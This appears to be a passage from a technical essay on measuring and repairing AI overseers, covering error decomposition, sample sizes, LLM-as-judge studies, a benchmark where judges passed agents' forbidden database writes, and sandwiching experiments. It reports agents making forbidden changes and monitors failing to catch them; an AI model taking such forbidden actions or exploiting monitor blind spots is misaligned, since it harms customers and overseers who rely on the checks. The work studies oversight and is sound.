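It also makes sense to compute the split separately for each kind of case. In the coding example, practice removes 4 points on short runs and 12 on runs with several agents. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. The average change looks harmless, but the model could be much less accurate for some group of patients.

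The maths judges come close to providing real data for the four cells. Singh and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 24-billion-parameter model from the same company on the same answers, either old or new, and tested them on the same new answers. With DPO, retraining on new answers gained the smaller judge 4.3 points and the larger one 7.6. Practice helped the stronger judge more, the reverse of the worked example, so whichever repair is counted second gets the larger figure. Mismatch accounts for 4.3 points if practice is counted first, 7.6 if skill is, and about 6 on average.

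Size is only a rough stand-in for skill, and the 3.3-point difference between the two gains is uncertain. Each test had 2,500 pairs of answers, so if the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval could be as wide as plus or minus 3.9 points. On a second dataset of multiple-choice questions, with a slightly different training method, the larger judge again gained more, but the difference was smaller (4.4 points versus 3.2). These results are at least a reason not to assume that a more capable overseer needs less practice.

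### How many cases the split needs

The 8 points of mismatch are a difference between two estimated error rates, and both estimates depend on which cases happened to be in the sample. With 200 separate cases for each overseer, the 95% interval around the difference is

±1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) = ±0.086,

or 8.6 points either way. The true mismatch could be nothing, or it could be 16 points. The other quantities have these intervals:

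| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval with 200 separate cases per overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, practice first | 8 points | ±8.6 |
| Capability gap, practice first | 17 points | ±6.5 |
| Mismatch, average of both orders | 6.5 points | ±5.0 |
| Interaction | 3 points | ±10.0 |

The average is more precise than the single-order figure because it uses all four sets of verdicts. The interaction is much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the 8-point effect requires about 470 cases per overseer and the 3-point interaction about 4,500. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) presents a general formula for such calculations and suggests, from an example with plausible values, that new tests of language models should have at least 1,000 questions. That many would be more than enough for the main parts of the split but far too few for this interaction.

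A team can do much better by giving all four overseers the same cases. Some runs are hard for everyone, and with separate samples one overseer may get more of them by bad luck. On shared cases this luck cancels out. The variance of the difference between two overseers *A* and *B* is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

and the last term, the covariance, is large if they tend to fail on the same cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison as a general practice, because it adds statistical power at no cost.

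Suppose practice corrects 10 of every 100 verdicts and makes 2 correct ones wrong. The error rate still falls from 30% to 22%, but the interval with 200 shared cases is only ±4.7 points, and about 140 cases give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The gain from using shared cases depends on how many verdicts change in each direction, which a small pilot can estimate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can estimate by simulation how many cases are needed for a given degree of overlap in difficulty.

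Sharing cases also saves expert time. Four separate samples of 200 need 800 reference verdicts, while one shared sample needs 200. The contractor who checked the screen recordings in *AgentHorizon* averaged 15 minutes per verdict. At that rate, sharing cuts the work from 200 hours to 50.

All these figures hold only if the cases are independent. If the 200 cases are runs from only 40 coding tasks, or 40 runs that a judge scored five times each, the uncertainty is larger than the figures show, and the calculation has to cluster the cases by task or run.

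Human overseers remember cases they have already judged, which is a problem when the same cases are used before and after practice. The team can avoid this by randomly dividing the cases into two equal sets. Half the reviewers judge the first set before practice and the second set after it, and the other reviewers do the reverse. Every case then has verdicts from before and after practice, but nobody judges it twice. This is less precise than having the same person judge each case both times, but it still balances difficulty between the two rounds. Reviewers should also get no feedback on these test cases until the study is over.

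Reviewers may improve just from spending more time judging. The newcomers to breast MRI improved slightly during their test, without feedback. A comparison group that spends the same hours on familiar cases would show how much reviewers improve without seeing the deployment cases.

A language model doesn't remember a case if each verdict starts in a fresh session, but it may have learned about the case in training. Singh and colleagues tested their judges on new answers to questions from the training set and on new answers to new questions. Nearly all the judges did worse on the new questions. If practice and test cases share questions or coding tasks, the judge will score higher after practice than it would in real use, and the team will overestimate the mismatch. The team should divide its material by question or task before anyone practises.

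### Where the extra errors come from

The four-cell design requires an experiment, but a team whose only data are labelled cases from before and after a change can still find out where the extra errors arose. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the rise in a model's error into three terms. Its method is designed for models that predict an outcome from a set of features, but it works for an overseer if we treat the correct verdict as the outcome.

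Let *P* be the familiar cases and *Q* the deployment cases. For cases with features *x*, such as a certain length and number of agents, *R*<sub>P</sub>(*x*) is the overseer's error rate among familiar cases and *R*<sub>Q</sub>(*x*) its error rate among deployment cases. *S* is a made-up mix of cases, called the shared distribution, that gives most weight to features common in both sets. Writing *E* for an average over one of these mixes, the rise in error is

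*E*<sub>Q</sub>[*R*<sub>Q</sub>] − *E*<sub>P</sub>[*R*<sub>P</sub>] = (*E*<sub>S</sub>[*R*<sub>P</sub>] − *E*<sub>P</sub>[*R*<sub>P</sub>]) + *E*<sub>S</sub>[*R*<sub>Q</sub> − *R*<sub>P</sub>] + (*E*<sub>Q</sub>[*R*<sub>Q</sub>] − *E*<sub>S</sub>[*R*<sub>Q</sub>]).

The first term is the rise in the error rate from seeing more of the harder cases already in the familiar set. The second compares error rates on cases that look the same before and after the change, so it measures the effect of changes in how those cases relate to their right answers. The third is the rise from cases that were rare or absent before the change.

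In the coding example, short and long runs appear in both sets, but runs with several agents appear only in the new one. A simple choice of *S* is half short runs and half long ones. The judge's old error rates average 19.5% on that mix, 7.5 points above its original 12%. Its new error rates average 23.5% on the same mix, which adds 4 points. The remaining 6.5 points bring the total to 30%.

| Term | Points in the coding example | First guess at the cause | When the guess is wrong |
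|---|---|---|---|
| Harder but familiar cases | 7.5 | Lack of skill | Earlier practice included too few of these cases |
| Changed link between case and right answer | 4 | Mismatch | The overseer can't see the information it needs, or the panel has changed its standard |
| Rare or unseen cases | 6.5 | Mismatch | The new cases are hard even after practice |

The two terms that suggest mismatch add up to 10.5 points, but practice removed only 8. Practice eliminated the effect of the changed link, while many of the runs with several agents remained too hard. The decomposition gives the team an idea of what to try, but it can't replace the trial because it uses no data on the overseer after practice.

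Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job, and they found a different repair for each term. One model, trained on people in West Virginia, was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The second term, for the changed link, accounted for 6.3 of the 8.4 points of accuracy lost in the detailed estimate. The researchers had deliberately withheld education level from the model. When they added it and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. By analogy, an overseer with a large second term may need to see the test log more than it needs practice.

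In another test, the model was trained only on people aged 25 or under, many of them students, and then made predictions for people of all ages. Unseen cases accounted for 17.2 points, nearly the whole drop in accuracy. Adding people of all ages to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, the sort of improvement we would hope for from practice.

A third model was trained on people of all ages, but far too many of them were young. The rise in error came from rare cases (5.2 points) and harder but familiar ones (2.0 points). Giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. So errors on "harder but familiar" cases don't always mean that the overseer has reached the limit of its skill. It may have had too few of the right cases to learn from.

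When cases have many features, a team can estimate the terms by training a second model to classify each case as coming from the familiar set or the deployment set. The team gives more weight to the cases this model can't classify confidently, which are the shared ones. It then recalculates the overseer's error rate on each set with those weights and takes the differences between the error rates to get the terms.

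The boundary between the first and third terms is partly arbitrary. With the formula that Cai and colleagues prefer for *S*, the three terms in the coding example are 5.7, 4.0 and 8.3 points instead of 7.5, 4 and 6.5. They regard the first and third terms as similar for most purposes and warn against reading much into how errors divide between them. That is reasonable for a prediction model, but the division matters for overseers because one term suggests a lack of skill and the other suggests unfamiliarity.

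The split also depends on how the cases are described. In a study of satellite images, a standard model lost 7.4 points on later images, almost all from the first and third terms. A second model, trained to represent earlier and later images similarly, lost 7.0 points, but 5.3 of those came from a different term, the changed link. The second model was hardly any better than the first on the later images.

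### A bound on the error in a new setting

A well-known piece of theory seems to offer the split without any verdicts on deployment cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a classifier can do in a new setting when its labelled examples all come from an old one. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, their result is

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½*d* + λ.

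The first term is the familiar error rate, 12% in the example. The second term, ½*d*, compares how often two judges of the type in question disagree with each other on the old cases and on the new ones. It is the largest difference between those two rates over all possible pairs of judges. It can be estimated without knowing the right verdicts, because it depends only on how different the two sets of cases look to judges of this type. The third term, λ (lambda), is the lowest sum of error rates on the two sets that any single judge of this type can achieve.

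The proof uses that best judge as a benchmark. On a new case, the overseer can be wrong only if it disagrees with the benchmark or the benchmark is wrong. The overseer disagrees with the benchmark at most ½*d* more often on new cases than on old ones. On old cases, they disagree only if at least one is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the three terms.

Treating ½*d* as the mismatch and λ as the capability gap is only partly right. If λ is large, no judge of this type does well on both sets, and more learning from old cases is unlikely to help. But λ can also be large for a skilled overseer. If the company changes its rules so that identical runs now deserve the opposite verdict, no single judge can be right under both sets of rules, yet an overseer would learn the new ones with a little practice.

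The larger problem is that the result is only an upper limit, so the true error can be anywhere below it. Suppose two possible judges agree on every short run and disagree on all other runs. They disagree on 20% of the old runs and 80% of the new ones, so ½*d* is 60 points. Suppose also that no judge of this type has a lower combined error than the one that has practised, which gets 12% of old runs and 22% of new ones wrong. Then λ is 34 points, and the bound is 12 + 60 + 34 = 106%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound doesn't rule out any value.

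*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) explains that how tight the bound is depends on the size of the set of possible judges. A smaller set can reduce *d*, but it can also raise λ, which nobody can measure without reference verdicts on the new cases. Allowing very flexible judges can lower λ but raise *d*. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) shows that the bound can be uninformative even when a flexible neural network makes λ small. For human reviewers, it isn't clear what the set of possible judges would be.

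### When past records cannot give the split

The four error rates give a meaningful split only if each repair changes one thing. If practice comes with a clearer rubric or a new search tool, its measured effect will include the effects of those improvements. The cases, the reference verdicts and the time allowed must be the same for all four overseers, and the panel must reach its verdicts without seeing the overseers' verdicts. The agent must also stay the same during the study, because comparing successive versions of an agent requires a separate study design. The test cases have to be a random sample of deployment cases, since a split measured only on cases from user complaints applies only to those cases.

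Past records usually contain only one of the four cells, the present overseer without practice, plus its error rate on familiar cases. Two overseers can have identical records, with 12% errors before the change and 30% after it, and still need different repairs. Practice might bring one of them back to 12% and leave the other at 30%. More records of the same kind would make both error rates more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two overseers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts a judge's results using a calibration sample, a set of cases with reference verdicts, but this correction doesn't separate lack of skill from unfamiliarity either.

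Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same difficulty, which can be adapted to an overseer. In this version, a simple program predicts the quality of a run as half the number of checks the agent made. In one company, extra checks cause better work, and a new agent makes more checks, raising their average number from 1 to 3. In another, better work causes extra checks, and a new agent does better work, raising average quality from 1 to 3. The program's mean squared error rises by exactly 2 in both companies, but the cause is the number of checks in the first and the quality of the work in the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attributing the rise correctly requires knowing how the data came about, which generally can't be determined from the data alone.

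Their method also assumes that every kind of case in the new setting already occurred in the old one, because it works by reweighting the old cases. In the coding example, half of the new runs involve several agents and none of the old ones do, so the team cannot learn how the judge will do on multi-agent runs by reweighting the old runs.

Records without any verdicts on deployment cases are weaker still. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with cases at evenly spaced points on a line. The old cases are at odd-numbered points and are all bad, while the new cases are at even-numbered points and are all good. The overseer passes everything to one side of a cut-off and rejects the rest. The two sets look almost the same to such an overseer, and the rule for the right verdict never changes. But an overseer that learned from the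 old cases rejects everything, so it gets nearly all the new ones wrong. The paper proves that similar-looking cases and a constant rule are not enough for any learning method to rule out such failures. It also shows that reweighting the old cases can help a great deal in one task and do serious harm in another, even though the old data are identical.

A company's records can sometimes replace an experiment. If the company assigned cases to reviewers at random and introduced reviewers to a new agent at different times, their results at each stage would show the effect of practice. This works only if ability didn't affect when reviewers started or whether they stayed. If the best reviewers moved to the new agent first, or the worst ones left after a month, experience would look more useful than it was.

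A team that can collect only one more set of verdicts should usually get them from its present overseer after practice. In the worked example, those verdicts show that the mismatch accounts for 8 points of the error rate and the capability gap for at most 22. The team then needs the more skilled overseer only if a 22% error rate is too high.

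## Testing whether an overseer lacks the skill

An error that persists after practice may come from a lack of skill, but it can also come from a time limit, a missing document or a badly aimed question. A team can check for these other causes before paying for a more capable overseer.

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the overseer solve the task itself? | It knows enough, but it may still misjudge other answers | Its verdicts are suspect, unless judging is easier than solving |
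| Does the error persist on familiar cases? | Unfamiliarity can't be the whole cause | Unfamiliarity is the likely cause |
| Does it persist with ample time? | Haste isn't the cause | The overseer needs more time per case |
| Does it persist with a reference answer, the missing document or a tool? | The overseer can't use the help, or the fault is in the instructions or the reference standard | The overseer lacked what the help supplied |
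| Does a more capable overseer make the same error on the same cases? | Missing information or a faulty reference standard becomes more likely | Skill matters, if both overseers had the same information and practice |

### Solving the task and judging it

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared five language-model judges' ability to answer each question with their ability to judge responses to it. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions for the study, in 80 two-part conversations. One question is about what a business's accounts should show on 31 December if it leases telephones for two years from 1 April, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The $21,000 total is spread evenly over the two years, so the accounts should show an expense of $7,875 for the nine months, of which $4,875 is still unpaid. A response that counts only the $3,000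 already paid as the expense could look just as correct to someone who doesn't know this rule.

The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older public test, after finding faults in 15 of its 40 reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human grades. The finance professionals graded the responses to their own questions. After dropping the 14% of responses without a clear verdict, the researchers used five of the six models as judges. People had graded each judge's own answers, so the researchers knew which questions that judge could solve.

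The table shows how well the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. The figures are Cohen's kappa between the judges and the human graders, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
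| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did worse at grading responses to the questions it had itself answered wrongly. With the expert's answer to compare against, Llama did almost as well on those questions as on the others, so the responses can't have been hard to grade for a judge that knew the solution.

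This weakness can't be seen in a judge's average score. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so most of its verdicts were on questions where it was fairly reliable. Averages can mislead even more when a judge grades one response at a time. Suppose 90 of 100 responses to easy questions are right, but only 20 of 100 responses to hard questions are. A judge that passes every response to an easy question and rejects every response to a hard one agrees with the experts on 170 of the 200. Its kappa is 0.70, even though it can't tell a right response from a wrong one on any question.

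GPT-4o may have benefited from this effect. On single responses without a reference, its kappa was 0.47 overall, 0.46 on questions it could answer, and 0.16 on questions it could not. The overall kappa is higher than either of the other two, as we would expect if GPT-4o partly based its judgments on how easy the question was.

Failing to solve a task doesn't prove that an overseer can't judge it. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 89 × 97 by multiplying. GPT-4o and Llama offer some support for this, since both stayed above chance when choosing between two responses to questions they couldn't answer. But the two responses often came from models of very different quality, which Krumdick and colleagues note can make the choice fairly straightforward. When the judges graded single responses to questions they couldn't answer, kappa was only 0.03 to 0.18.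 For finance and maths questions like these, a judge's own wrong answer is a good reason to distrust its verdict, but it is a weaker reason when an answer is easy to check, as a factorisation is.

Solving a task doesn't guarantee good judgement either. GPT-4o scored 0.46 on single responses to questions it had answered correctly. An overseer can know one way to reach the answer and still miss a mistake in someone else's solution.

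The two tests have to cover the same questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes three models that scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part of a Polish legal exam, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded exam work, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'. Both results suggest that the models' legal knowledge was weak, but a team can't tell from an exam total which verdicts to distrust.

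### Familiar cases and ample time

An overseer may fail a task only because it has never seen one like it. Llama answered 85% of the questions from MT-Bench, which had been public since 2023, but only 46% of the new finance questions. The lower score could reflect a capability gap, if the finance questions are harder, or a distribution mismatch, if Llama had seen many more questions like the old ones.

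Testing the overseer on familiar cases helps to separate lack of skill from unfamiliarity. In the earlier coding example, the judge got 32% of long runs wrong even when they came from the agent's old version, which was familiar to it. Unfamiliarity with the new version can't have caused those errors. If the judge had made almost no errors on the old long runs, the team would have had good reason to suspect that unfamiliarity caused its errors on the new ones. As with subtraction, the comparison has to be between cases of the same kind, such as long runs with long runs.

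The team also needs to know what the overseer has practised on. A human reviewer's work history may show this, but developers of commercial language models seldom publish their training data in enough detail. The team may therefore have to give the overseer practice. Even then, an error that persists is only evidence that this amount of practice was not enough, since improvement can come late, as it did when the trainees graded the quality of prostate scans.

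To test for haste, a team can randomly assign cases to reviewers with the normal time limit and comparable reviewers with none. Suppose the limit is five minutes, and reviewers miss 30% of the faults with it and 12% without it. With more time, such reviewers can find more than half of the faults they now miss, so longer reviews would help more than more skilled reviewers. If both groups miss 30%, the team can rule out the time limit as the cause but still has to check whether the reviewers had the information they needed.

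The nearest equivalent for a language model is to allow it more reasoning before it gives a verdict. Running the same judge several times is different. Krumdick and colleagues let their judges reason step by step and took the majority verdict from five runs, but the judges still did badly on questions they couldn't answer.

### Supplying the answer

A reference answer removes the hardest part of many judging tasks, which is working out the right answer. On single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B's agreement with experts had a kappa of 0.24 without a reference and 0.63 with an expert's reference. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had 0.47 without a reference and 0.68 with the expert's. The weaker judge with a good reference therefore agreed with the experts more than the stronger judge did without one.

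Qwen could evidently compare a response with a correct solution but often couldn't produce the solution itself. It lacked skill at judging unaided, and providing a correct solution makes up for much of that. The result doesn't show whether practice on finance questions would also have helped.

Some of the improvement may come from how the annotators worked. They graded with the same reference answers and were told to treat them as correct, so a judge given those references would share any mistake the annotators took from them. The researchers also tested the judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using GPT-4o's verified answers as references instead of the experts'. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with the experts'. About two-thirds of the gain therefore appeared with references that the annotators had not graded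 against, which limits this concern.

When the researchers edited the experts' answers to make them wrong, kappa on the same questions fell to 0.21. On pairs that GPT-4o couldn't answer, using its own unverified answer as the reference also lowered its kappa, from 0.30 to 0.16. A team that runs this test has to verify its references first, or it may blame the overseer for following a wrong one.

Giving the judge a tool can isolate a narrower weakness. In the telephone lease example, a calculator will correct the verdict if the judge chooses the right method but gets the sum wrong, but not if it chooses the wrong method.

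### Supplying the rules

A missing document is a different problem, because skill cannot replace a rule that the overseer has never seen. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested whether a missing policy explained a judge's errors on tau2-bench. There, an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change their records in a database. Im ran 2,160 conversations, called episodes, on 90 tasks.

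The benchmark checks the final database and the agent's required actions against an answer key. Companies that deploy such agents usually have no answer key, so Im also had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge each episode from the transcript and the log of the agent's actions. In one episode, a customer asks for a cancellation that the airline's policy doesn't allow. The agent cancels the reservation anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the episode.

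When the judge assessed an episode twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Random slips can therefore explain very little of the disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement was in one direction, with the judge passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark scored as failures.

The benchmark's scoring has faults, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes. They recorded whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The judge passed all 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden write, meaning that it changed the database when it should have refused.

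The human annotators had reached their verdicts from the policy, the transcript and the record of changes. The judge hadn't seen the policy, and the program that prepared its input had shortened long transcripts, so missing information could plausibly explain its errors. Im tested both possibilities. The judge again passed all 11 when it had the policy, 10 when it had complete transcripts but no policy, and 11 when it had both. The missing policy was therefore not the main problem for this judge.

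The judge may still have overlooked the decisive lines in a long transcript. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested for such lapses of attention on a different task. Its judges read a user's past conversations with an assistant and decided whether the assistant's latest response used that history properly, gave too little weight to something relevant or used something that didn't apply. For example, a user who once insisted on online-only arrangements might later prefer a mix of online and in-person ones. A response that still follows the old requirement is then wrong.

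When the researchers highlighted the relevant passages, the judges recognised only slightly more errors. This suggests that the judges struggle less with finding a fact than with deciding how it should affect the response. On a shared set of cases, people recognised 94.4% of the responses that gave too little weight to relevant information, while the best judge recognised 63.9%. The gap would probably be smaller on a pass-or-fail question, because the judges noticed a problem in 26.6% of these responses but labelled it as the opposite error.

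### A more capable overseer on the same cases

Im then gave the 120 labelled episodes, with complete transcripts, to two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also includes the benchmark's own scoring and a rule that uses no language model. The rule rejects an episode if the agent changed the database when the task didn't call for it, or left it unchanged when the task required a change.

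| Overseer | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | All wrong write decisions passed (of 53) | Fully correct episodes passed (of 55) | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 47 | 54 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 46 | 55 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 39 | 51 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 43 | 52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 19 | 44 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 2 | 15 | 0.23 |
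| Simple rule | 0 | 29 | 53 | 0.42 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 13 | 46 | 0.59 |

The index, calculated from Im's counts, compares the 55 fully correct episodes with the 53 in which the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have, left it alone when it should have changed it, or made the wrong change. Im deliberately sampled episodes on which the scoring methods disagreed, so the indices describe this sample and not the agents' normal work.

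Without the policy, Sol distinguished good episodes from bad ones far better than GPT-4.1 mini did from the same transcripts. This suggests that GPT-4.1 mini lacks skill. But Sol still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes, and it raised more false alarms than GPT-4.1 mini.

With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but rejected 40 of the 55 correct episodes, and its index fell by nearly half. Im concludes that the policy made the model stricter without making it more discriminating. Part of the reason may be that Sol and the two annotators applied different standards. The annotators had trouble agreeing on what counted as following the policy, and they settled on accepting an episode if its final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected a misstep on the way. A judge that penalised every misstep would reject some episodes that the annotators accepted. Telling Sol the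 annotators' criterion would test this explanation without changing the model.

The simple rule caught every forbidden write and rejected only two correct episodes, but it used the answer key to tell whether each task called for a change, and none of the language models had that information. Its perfect score on the 11 forbidden writes is also nearly automatic, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if the answer key expected no change. Across all 53 wrong decisions, the rule caught 24, and its index is about the same as Sol's. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

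The rule's success therefore shows how useful one piece of information can be, not that the language models lacked skill. Giving the models that information would show how much of their shortfall came from not having it.

Comparisons between people are just as easy to misread. In the appendix-scan study described earlier, the experienced readers kept their advantage after 30 cases of practice, but that advantage may not reflect skill alone. Earlier work with appendix scans also predicted success, so the stronger readers were probably more familiar with the material too. The same doubt applies to Sol, a newer model that may have trained on conversations like these, since tau2-bench is public.

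### Distinctions an overseer cannot draw

Sometimes two cases that deserve different verdicts look identical to an overseer. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal account of this situation. Let *P*(*s*) be what the overseer perceives of a case *s*. Cases that it perceives identically form a group, and these groups divide up the whole set of cases, which is why Mahran calls the account a partition theory. The verdict *v* can depend on a case only through what the overseer perceives:

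*v*(*s*) = *g*(*P*(*s*)).

If *P*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) = *P*(*s*<sub>2</sub>), the overseer must give both cases the same verdict. If one deserves a pass and the other a rejection, the overseer gets at least one wrong.

Im's study contains a real example. In some episodes, a second model had to approve each database change before the agent could make it. The program that prepared this model's input kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the status of the customer's order began at character 950. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, and from the second rejection on, its stated reason was that nothing confirmed the order was still pending. Its input could have been the same if the order had already shipped.

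Suppose that 70% of the orders that look alike are pending and the rest have been shipped. The model has to treat them all alike, so the best it can do is approve every change and be wrong 30% of the time. More generally, an overseer's error rate can't fall below

Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *w*<sub>*c*</sub> × min(*p*<sub>*c*</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>*c*</sub>),

where *w*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of all cases that fall in group *c*, and *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of that group that deserves a pass. Practice can teach the overseer which verdict is more often right for each group, but it can't take the error rate below this limit.

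Whether the 800-character cut counts as a lack of skill depends on what we call the overseer. Mahran's theory works with either the bare model, for which prompts and tool results are inputs, or the whole deployed system. Treating the model alone as the overseer is more useful for choosing a repair, because the model never received the order's status, and raising a character limit is much cheaper than buying a better model.

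An overseer must be able to tell inputs apart to judge them well, but that ability isn't enough. A model that can copy its input word for word counts as telling every input apart, because its output differs whenever the input does. GPT-4.1 mini could presumably have quoted the forbidden cancellation from a complete transcript, yet it gave nearly all such episodes a passing verdict. The theory can prove that an overseer will fail when information is lost before the verdict, but it can't explain why an overseer with all the information doesn't use it.

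A team can look for such failures by changing only the decisive fact. It might edit the cancellation episode so that the customer's ticket does qualify for cancellation, then ask the judge for a verdict on each version. If the judge passes both, it isn't using the fact, though it may have noticed it. If it passes only the forbidden version, it notices the difference but may be misapplying the rule. If it correctly passes only the permitted version, the team can look elsewhere for the cause of the judge's other errors.

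Asking an overseer about its own blind spots doesn't work for cases it perceives identically, because its report depends on the same perceptions as its verdict. Repeated votes by one judge don't distinguish these cases either. Someone else has to separate them first.

A second overseer can help without being better overall if it draws distinctions that the current one misses. Im didn't test a combination of Sol and the simple rule, but the published counts give bounds on its results. The rule caught all six forbidden writes that Sol passed when it didn't have the policy. Rejecting an episode whenever either one did would therefore have caught at least 40 of the 53 wrong decisions, compared with 34 for Sol alone, and rejected at most 13 of the 55 correct episodes, compared with 11. A company could use this combination only if someone specified in advance which requests call for a change.

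## Remedies for a lack of skill

When an overseer lacks skill, a team can replace the overseer or provide help, such as an easier task, a written critique, a debate between two models, a mechanical check or more votes. Most of these remedies can also make up for unfamiliarity, so an improvement alone doesn't show whether the overseer lacked skill or familiarity.

### More capable and specialist overseers

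A replacement overseer has to be better at finding errors, and skill at solving problems is an imperfect guide to that. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests error-finding directly. It contains long worked solutions in medicine, science, maths, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Experts checked which solutions were correct and recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed ones. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 then judged whether each solution was correct and named any error they found.

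The table compares the best model on each set with human experts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge passes most of the correct solutions and few flawed ones. The last two columns show how often the judge named the same error as the reference experts. Another language model compared their descriptions to decide whether they matched.

| Material | F1, best model | F1, experts | Error named, best model | Error named, experts |
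|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but faulty reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |

Picking the best model after seeing the results overstates the models' performance. In addition, only one clinician served as the expert on the medical exam questions, while three clinicians voted on surgery, where the models had no advantage.

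The two scores can rank models differently. On graduate-level science solutions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was worse at naming the error. A judge that rejects a solution for the wrong reason may accept the next one with the same error. The ranking also changed with the subject. On arguments about code, o3-mini named errors about as well as the human experts, but it did very poorly on law, where the Claude models were strong. A team should therefore test a replacement on the kind of work the team does and ask it to name the error.

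A specialist may still be unfamiliar with the cases. A surgeon who starts reviewing AI-written advice knows surgery but may not know which mistakes the AI tends to make.

### Testing help for non-experts

If an AI system is better at a task than all its available overseers, nobody can check their verdicts, so researchers can't tell whether the help they give the overseers is working. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by testing the help on a task that experts can still judge. The model is better at the task than the non-experts but worse than the experts. The non-experts do the task with the model's help but without access to the experts, who then score the results. The researchers revise the help and repeat the process. If the non-experts come close to expert performance, the same help might work on tasks that have no experts.

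In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an early experiment of this kind. People answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and others from QuALITY, which asks about long stories. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the story. On both tests, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants said that strategies such as cross-examining the model helped.

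In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that people answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. People who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. It did not appear on QuALITY, as we would expect if nobody knew the answers in advance.

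The transcripts can't prove this, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. But the strategy would be enough to produce the original result. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answer to the other 60. An early model gets 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 wrong. A later model gets none of the 40 and 6 of the 60 wrong.

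| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the model alone | 70 | 94 |
| Right answers from the person and model together | 82 | 94 |
| Wrong answers that the person catches | 12 of 30 | 0 of 6 |
| Youden index of the person's verdicts | 0.40 | 0 |

With the early model, the person and model together are more accurate than either alone, although the person finds no errors by examining the model's reasoning. With the later model, the final answers are better, but the person approves every one. Deference stops being oversight once the model knows everything the person knows, because the person then has no independent grounds for rejecting an answer. A team that tracked only final accuracy would see it rise from 82% to 94%.

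### The confirmation bias experiments

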